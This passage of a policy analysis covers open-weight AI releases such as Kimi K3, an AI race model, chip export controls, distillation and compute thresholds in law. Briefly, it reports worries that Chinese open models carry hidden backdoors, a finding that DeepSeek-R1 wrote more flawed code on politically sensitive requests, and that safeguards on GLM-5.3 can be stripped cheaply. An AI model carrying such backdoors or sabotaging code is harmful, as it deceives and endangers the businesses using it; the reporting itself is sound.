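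The short-term half of this analysis fits the evidence on prices and use. Investment has not fallen, and NVIDIA's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. There is still some reason to worry about incentives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that as open models narrowed the gap, the competitive pressure on each closed developer roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year, and the private return on a better model fell further below its value to society. If the allegations about distillation are true, closed developers are also paying for much of the research behind open models, as *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues. So far, the expected rewards of leading seem to have outweighed these losses.

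### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled the longer-term worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

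A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then about what it can expect. It will accept defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of at most:

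s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is larger)

With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If an open release helps the second team cut the lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%.

The authors also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Solving the model for a few cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
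|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, while a wider range of capability reduces it, because skill then matters more than taking risks. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they can't respond to a narrow lead by cutting safety to almost nothing. The paper concludes that danger grows as teams know more. In the table, danger always rises when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing something, but learning about rivals as well can raise or lower it.

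These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one winner and one decision about safety, with no regulators, agreements or second chances. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although such work can improve the product by making an AI model follow instructions more reliably.

### What recent evidence says about racing

In this model, open release matters most if it brings a second team closer to the leader. When K3 launched, it trailed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the leader's nearest rival was another closed developer, and publishing K3's weights did little to change that lead. Release could matter more by adding teams, since a company that starts from a published model avoids the cost of pre-training. Extra teams can raise the danger considerably, as in the five-team case. But most companies that adapt open models are making customer-service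 assistants and coding tools, and lack the compute to compete for AGI.

Closed developers seem to respond quickly to open releases. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3, and Google released new models too. Some commentators suspected that American companies keep finished models in reserve to launch at such moments, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. Nobody can train a frontier model in a few days, so K3 could at most have changed the launch dates. To show that competition reduced safety, one would need to know whether the companies shortened their tests.

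*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in the 15 days after closed AI models were released and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones were. Investors apparently expect the two kinds of release to have different consequences. But long-term yields reflect expectations about growth, inflation and risk together, and many of the 15-day periods overlapped, so the result does not show that investors expect openness to bring AGI sooner.

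The result about information is the hardest to apply to open weights. Publishing weights lets rivals measure a model's abilities precisely, but benchmarks already reveal much the same about closed models that are on sale. Rivals are more uncertain about models that companies have not yet released. Telling them about those models could intensify a race, as the 2016 model predicts, but developers would also need some of that information to check whether everyone was keeping to an agreed limit. The 2016 model leaves out such agreements, so it cannot show whether secrecy would be safer than disclosure combined with a verifiable limit.

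## Using compute as a point of control

A limit on AI development is useful only if outsiders can check it, and compute is easier to check than most of what a developer does. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and power. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. Tens of thousands of chips in one building are hard to hide, whereas the weights of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive.

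People who want to control AI progress and think scale drives it tend to focus on compute. Governments restrict who can buy or rent advanced chips and use the amount of training compute to decide which developers have extra legal duties.

### Amodei's argument for chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that China can make only a limited number of chips itself, so under the scaling laws it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for military dominance or repression. This fear hardly depends on whether models are released with open weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Anthropic would also benefit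 commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

The scaling laws support a weaker claim than Amodei's. They relate compute to performance for a given set of methods, so they imply that a developer with less compute will trail an equally skilled one with more. At the slope measured on Llama models, a developer with a tenth of the compute would score about 9 index points lower, which is equivalent to eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

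How well the controls work depends on their purpose. Controls meant to preserve a lead can work for as long as the difference in compute lasts, because better methods tend to spread to both sides, but controls meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach can only delay it. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods alone make up for a tenfold shortage of compute in about 15 months. Amodei's main fear is about who leads. His second fear, that people will misuse capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, depends on what models can do rather than on who is ahead, and he says that chip controls help with it only indirectly.

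### How Chinese developers get American chips

Some of the chips reach China legally. In January 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300 and GB300, still cannot be sold there without a licence.

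Other chips are smuggled, though nobody knows how many. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates hundreds of thousands. That would be a substantial supply, since OpenAI's entire stock in 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s.

Stan focuses mainly on financing documents seen by Bloomberg. They describe a deal in August 2026 under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers and get no support from it.

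The documents give a rent of about $2 million per server, roughly 4.5 times the American rate, which is useful evidence whoever the customer was. A developer that paid this for all its chips would get less than a quarter as much compute for its money, which at the Llama slope would set it back about 6 index points, or five months. Export controls can therefore have an effect even when smugglers get around them. Most Chinese developers probably pay much less on average, because they also use legal imports, older chips and rented ones.

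Chips can also go to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Quartz (2026) traces this opening to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. A year later BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Enforcement is difficult even when a supplier has doubts about a customer. Nvidia says it cut off the data-centre company Megaspeed in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's chips.

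### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing time on chips it could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

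A new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule defines significant as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating in these units is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

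one H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. The rule thus leaves Chinese developers enough rented compute for experiments and serving customers, but too little to train a new frontier model quickly.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit. It also covers chips whose owner starts renting them to Chinese companies after the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details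 may change.

Much depends on what an exporter knows. A Chinese developer could rent compute through companies that hide the real user's identity, and a chain of sellers like the one in the Qingyang documents would be difficult to trace from abroad.

There are early signs that the rule matters. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Reuters reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price to rent a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. AI shares also fell sharply that month, so the rule may not be the only reason.

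### The allegations about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of breaking the chip rules and distilling American models, but published no evidence. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios also said that the company had a platform for large-scale distillation that switched access methods to avoid detection, and that it had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3.

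Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called open models like Kimi "excellent" that week and urged the United States to embrace them. He argued that shutting China out only pushes it to develop its own chips and software.

Technical evidence about the chips came in November. Before training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, which can depend on the kind of chip. Will DePue recovered traces of these starting values from published weights, then searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same four Chinese companies match an older generation. DePue confirmed the match for K3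 on a real Blackwell chip.

This makes the allegation about chips more plausible but does not show that Moonshot broke the law. The fingerprint identifies the hardware that created the starting weights, but training could have continued on other hardware. It also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Before 19 November, it was illegal for Moonshot's supplier to buy GB300 servers without a licence, but renting the same servers in Thailand was probably allowed under BIS's older opinions. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether such arrangements were legal. The Qingyang deal doesn't help answer this question, because the documents date it to the month after K3's launch.

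Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 in time. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 appeared, too late to affect most of K3's pre-training. Anthropic then had to disable the model for a while after 12 June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access. But fine-tuning on a few billion tokens of Fable 5's answers takes far less time than pre-training, so Fable 5 could have contributed to the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had already alleged.

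### Measures against distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute it never had. Amodei says distillation lets China "partially evade chip bans" and brings Chinese models within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. He wants the government to deter large-scale distillation without banning open-weight models. Kratsios similarly distinguished legitimate distillation from covert copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese developers were possible. Sanctions would make it harder for Moonshot to raise American money, but people could still download K3.

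Stopping distillation is harder than stopping a shipment of chips. Buying as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 (800,000 answers, or about 4 billion tokens) would cost only $200,000, even at $50 per million tokens. A buyer who used 1,000 accounts would need only 800 answers from each, which could look like ordinary use. Closed developers can hide their models' reasoning and look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions. Checking customers' identities also helps, but it burdens legitimate users.

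These defences seem to be having some effect. According to The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. One source said better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, better methods have already made up for part of the delay, but nobody outside Z.ai can compare GLM-5.4 with the larger model it was unable to finish.

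These safeguards against distillation protect only closed models. Anyone with enough chips can generate text from K3's weights without asking Moonshot, so at best the safeguards stop a developer from using distillation to surpass the best open-weight model.

### Whether controls work or only delay

Nearly any control causes some delay. A better test is whether the delay persists, which depends on how fast each side's compute grows. Suppose an American developer increases its compute fivefold a year and a Chinese one starts with a tenth as much. Using the Llama slope and assuming equally good methods:

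| What happens to the Chinese developer's compute | Gap after three years | Time behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| It also grows fivefold a year | 9 points | 8 months |
| It halves once, then grows fivefold a year | 12 points | 10 months |
| It grows 2.5-fold a year | 17 points | 15 months |
| It grows tenfold a year | 1 point | Under a month |

Closing one source of chips would have an effect like that in the second row if developers lost their rented compute once and then found other ways to grow. The controls would have a larger effect if they slowed growth every year, as in the third row. They would fail if domestic chips and smuggling allowed the growth shown in the last row.

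The lag between Chinese models and the frontier is a less reliable guide to the controls' effect, because distillation and release timing also affect it. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of controls, but no one can observe how close they would have come without the controls. More informative measures would be the total compute available to Chinese developers, the premium they pay for smuggled chips, and the size of the training runs they attempt.

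Slower releases would leave users of Moonshot's models further behind the closed frontier. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot published a model that close every six months, its best model would be about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average would be about eight months. Other developers could fill the gap, though, and American ones such as Amazon aren't subject to these controls.

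Whether the controls work in the longer run will probably depend on China's own chip production. Z.ai already has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips. Huang's argument that the controls speed up China's chipmaking is plausible, but Nvidia would profit from selling to China, and China had reasons to build its own chips anyway. Amodei proposes to stop selling China chipmaking equipment as well. That addresses the main threat to the controls, but it requires cooperation from other countries, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

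### Why controls cannot reach published weights

Even if Moonshot lost all its chips, K3 would remain on computers around the world, and companies outside China could continue to run it. Chip controls can reduce the number of copies that Chinese companies run and delay or prevent the next model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right points in the chain.

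BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added US export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The government never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed its controls on weights. Those controls would not have affected K3, because they excluded models that anyone could download.

Published weights also make later chip controls less effective. A developer cut off from large numbers of chips may be unable to train a model like K3 from scratch but still able to improve K3 itself, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Each open release gives such a developer a better model to start from.

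### Legal duties that depend on training compute

Some laws use compute to decide which models need closer attention. Lawmakers need a rule that developers can apply before a model is finished, and the planned amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is one of the few things developers know by then.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
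| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

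In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York amended its law to follow California's more closely. The European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risks, which a company can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

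Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size and training text of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula C = 6ND gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to train on 42 trillion tokens. If a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, computing time costs about $14 million at the European threshold and $140 million at the American one, so most universities and start-ups will never reach either.

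For a mixture-of-experts model such as K3, N counts only the active weights, about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Moonshot may well have used more text, and compute for reinforcement learning also counts, so K3 could be above the threshold.

### What a FLOP threshold misses

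A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow, but the models just below it also get better. Training Kimi K2.5 took little more than half the compute that triggers the European duties, yet it scored over 20 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fall below all three thresholds in about 15 months.

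The American threshold already misses important models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Anthropic's McCandlish. If that figure includes all the training the California law counts, the law's duties for individual frontier models did not apply to those models. Anthropic may still have duties as a company if it has trained at least one model above the threshold.

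Distillation creates a different gap, because neither the European law nor California's explicitly counts the compute another company used to train the model being distilled. The European law does count the compute a developer uses to produce synthetic training text, and California's counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-weight student that learned from R1 would count for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from Alibaba's original pre-training. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. But to enforce such a rule, a regulator would have to know where a student's training text came from, and developers accused of covert distillation have strong reason to hide that.

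A model's training compute total doesn't include inference compute, so longer reasoning can make the model more capable without changing that total. This matters especially for open-weight models. A developer can test a hosted model at the longest reasoning it offers, but someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can run it for longer or combine thousands of attempts.

### Using compute as a first filter

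Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it could still be useful for deciding which models to examine. Developers can calculate it before training, and chip rentals and electricity use leave records that an auditor can check. It is also harder to fake than a test score. Without a compute threshold, a regulator would have to test thousands of small models or rely on developers to voluntarily report the dangerous ones.

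A compute threshold should err on the side of being too low, because testing some harmless models unnecessarily is better than letting a dangerous one go untested. That favours the lower European threshold over the American one, provided the first tests are cheap and few further duties apply to models that pass. The European approach also suits such a rough measure better, because officials can add models below the threshold and companies can argue that models above it should be exempt.

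Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold as methods improve, but a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would soon bring it down to a level that small companies can reach. They could instead base the threshold on a company's total spending on research compute. Final training runs are a small share of that spending, so making one run much smaller would barely change the total. A spending threshold would cover companies that produce highly capable models from modest training runs, but it would still miss a small group that downloads a strong open-weight model and fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose.

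## How governments and companies have responded to open release

Rules based on training compute apply to developers, so they may not cover a group that starts from published weights. Governments have therefore also had to decide whether to support open release, monitor what people publish, test models or restrict who may use them. The United States has considered all four options since 2024 and has mostly chosen to support release.

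### American policy before Kimi K3

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, carried it out and concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, check it against warning signs chosen in advance and be ready to act.

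The main geopolitical worry then was that rival countries would learn from American weights. NTIA noted that leading labs had already built models on the design of Meta's Llama 2, and warned that such work could undercut chip export controls. By 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and American officials worried about depending on them.

The Trump administration moved from monitoring open models to supporting them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It let developers decide whether to release their models, proposed easier access to compute for start-ups and academics, and told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" have promoted open AI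 while leaving most of its risks unaddressed.

Some officials wanted to go further against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
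- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host such models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of these colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the summer of 2026. The administration had also begun to complain about distillation. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised action against distillation in an April memo.

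### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later Axios reported signs that the administration could ban advanced Chinese models. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside, had already written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The New York Times later reported that the options under discussion included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a summary by The Decoder.

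OpenAI did not ask for a ban, though it had much to gain from one, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support it. By then, Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were defending open models in general but accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out that this distinction would let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights as such.

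NVIDIA published an open letter on 24 July in response to the talk of a ban. Its 25 signatories asked the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared data sets, tools and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They wanted laws and contracts to deal with unlawful extraction from closed models, without broad limits on distillation. Many of them would profit from this policy. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and several others build products on open weights.

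That explanation fits Google and OpenAI less well, because both depend on closed models. They abstained at first but signed the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, and Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business.

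Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He proposed three other measures:

- The government should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop the smuggling of chips.
- It should deter large-scale distillation.
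- It should require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

He argues against a ban on the grounds that people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would not stop the attacks. This is convincing about misuse, but it does not address some officials' main worry, which is that the models might harm the businesses that use them. Semafor quotes a warning from Senator Tom Cotton that Chinese open-weight models might contain hidden backdoors and that audits give only limited assurance. There is some evidence of related faults. Just Security cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike still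 signed the letter, so it evidently thought the problem manageable.

### What the American government has done since

No general ban followed. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains that the framework builds on an order Trump signed in June, which lets the government access certain models during the 30 days before release. Companies submit models voluntarily, and the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art scores in cybersecurity and hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text states that nothing in it restricts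 open models after release.

Exempting open models seems backwards, since testing before release matters most when the developer cannot correct the model afterwards. A reasonable defence is that American open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, so a dangerous ability will probably appear in a closed model first, and testing that model gives early warning about the open ones. This defence would fail if an American developer published the weights of a frontier model or, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, specialised an open model in hacking. Xinhua reports that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump.

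The US government has been slow to restrict Chinese developers. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some of them to the Entity List. By 15 October it had taken no such step over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The case of Z.ai, listed since January 2025 under its Chinese name, Zhipu, suggests that listing does less than its supporters hope. Just Security notes that the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.ai's models. The list mainly limits exports to a company, and downloading the company's free weights does not involve exporting anything to it.

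Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. Zhou describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

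The clause on derived models closes a loophole but will be hard to apply. An American company might fine-tune a model that another developer had trained partly on Qwen's answers, and neither a buyer nor an inspector could easily tell, as with Cursor's Composer 2. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing what to put in the defence bill.

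Monitoring has also increased. CAISI has published tests of several Chinese models, and in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. The committees' joint report on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites the advisory and recommends sharing information about threats.

The US government's support for open models has been weaker in practice than in speeches. The Decoder reports that after protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. But Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, observed that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Its science office also still had to deliver an AI plan then. The industry has continued to lobby. Dille (2026), in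 *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked Congress to protect access to these models, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from lower costs.

### What companies have done themselves

Zhou describes new defences against distillation that Anthropic announced in October. Customers can no longer edit a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage detector looks for accounts that extract abilities in bulk, and Anthropic then cuts their quotas, bans them or charges them for requests that return nothing useful. The company reported that these measures cut extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

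Anthropic puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a company with 10 million honest customers could flag up to 10,000 of them. Anthropic admits that the defences cost it revenue and may disrupt legitimate users. It has asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because otherwise the copying will move to whichever service has the weakest protection. Sacks suggested that such defences might make government action on open models less urgent.

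Other companies have tried to compete with the Chinese developers. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights, so it needs less than a fifth as much memory as K3 at the same precision. It uses 23 billion of those weights for each token. NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was reportedly discussing a closer relationship.

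### The European exemptions and where they end

The EU supports open release but still regulates it. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two. Those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there.

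To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. K3's licence would probably fail because it makes large hosts negotiate with Moonshot, but the MIT licence used for DeepSeek-R1 would pass.

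The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Commission presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so it would have to meet the full duties whatever its licence.

Those duties fit closed models better. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but an order to Moonshot would not delete copies already downloaded in the EU. The duty to protect weights from theft serves no purpose once they are public. The EU's voluntary code of practice drops its security commitments for any model less capable than one whose weights people can already download. An open release by a Chinese developer can therefore free a French developer from those commitments for a less capable closed model.

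European law also puts few duties on people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If K3 took 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, that threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars of compute can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. At $2 an hour for a chip averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $5,000 buys 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the threshold for K3 is almost 900 times higher. The rule exempts people who remove safeguards as well as small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes.

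The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that uncritically adopting Chinese open models would replace Europe's dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

### China's support for openness, and its draft controls

China's government has promoted open release for years. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he warned about how fast AI is advancing (The Wire China, 2026).

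Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to the companies' best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington.

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register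 listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, CNAS interprets the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models, and considers what this would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI under its own control. The shift is still only potential, because the draft does not forbid open release, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later. But the exemption for public technology covers only technology that is already public. If the final list includes frontier models, Moonshot would presumably need a licence before it could upload a successor to K3, however simple the form. The Chinese government could then stop a release without changing its general support for openness.

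Rules on API access also affect sovereignty. A refusal to license the weights would still let foreigners buy access to the model through servers in China. But a country that had planned its public services around downloading the next Chinese model would have to send its data abroad, use older weights or find another supplier.

### Five proposals, tested at the border

The main proposals differ in what they demand and of whom.

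| Proposal | What it would require | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Stop using Chinese models and software built on them | Federal agencies and their suppliers in the current bills, or all American companies in the widest version |
| Compulsory testing | Test for dangerous abilities before release or sale | Developers of all highly capable models, open or closed |
| Licensing | Get official permission before publishing weights | Developers within the government's reach |
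| Safe harbour | Meet safety conditions in return for protection from some lawsuits | Nobody, since developers choose whether to take part |
| Public funding | Pay for American open-weight models | Only the developers that accept the money |

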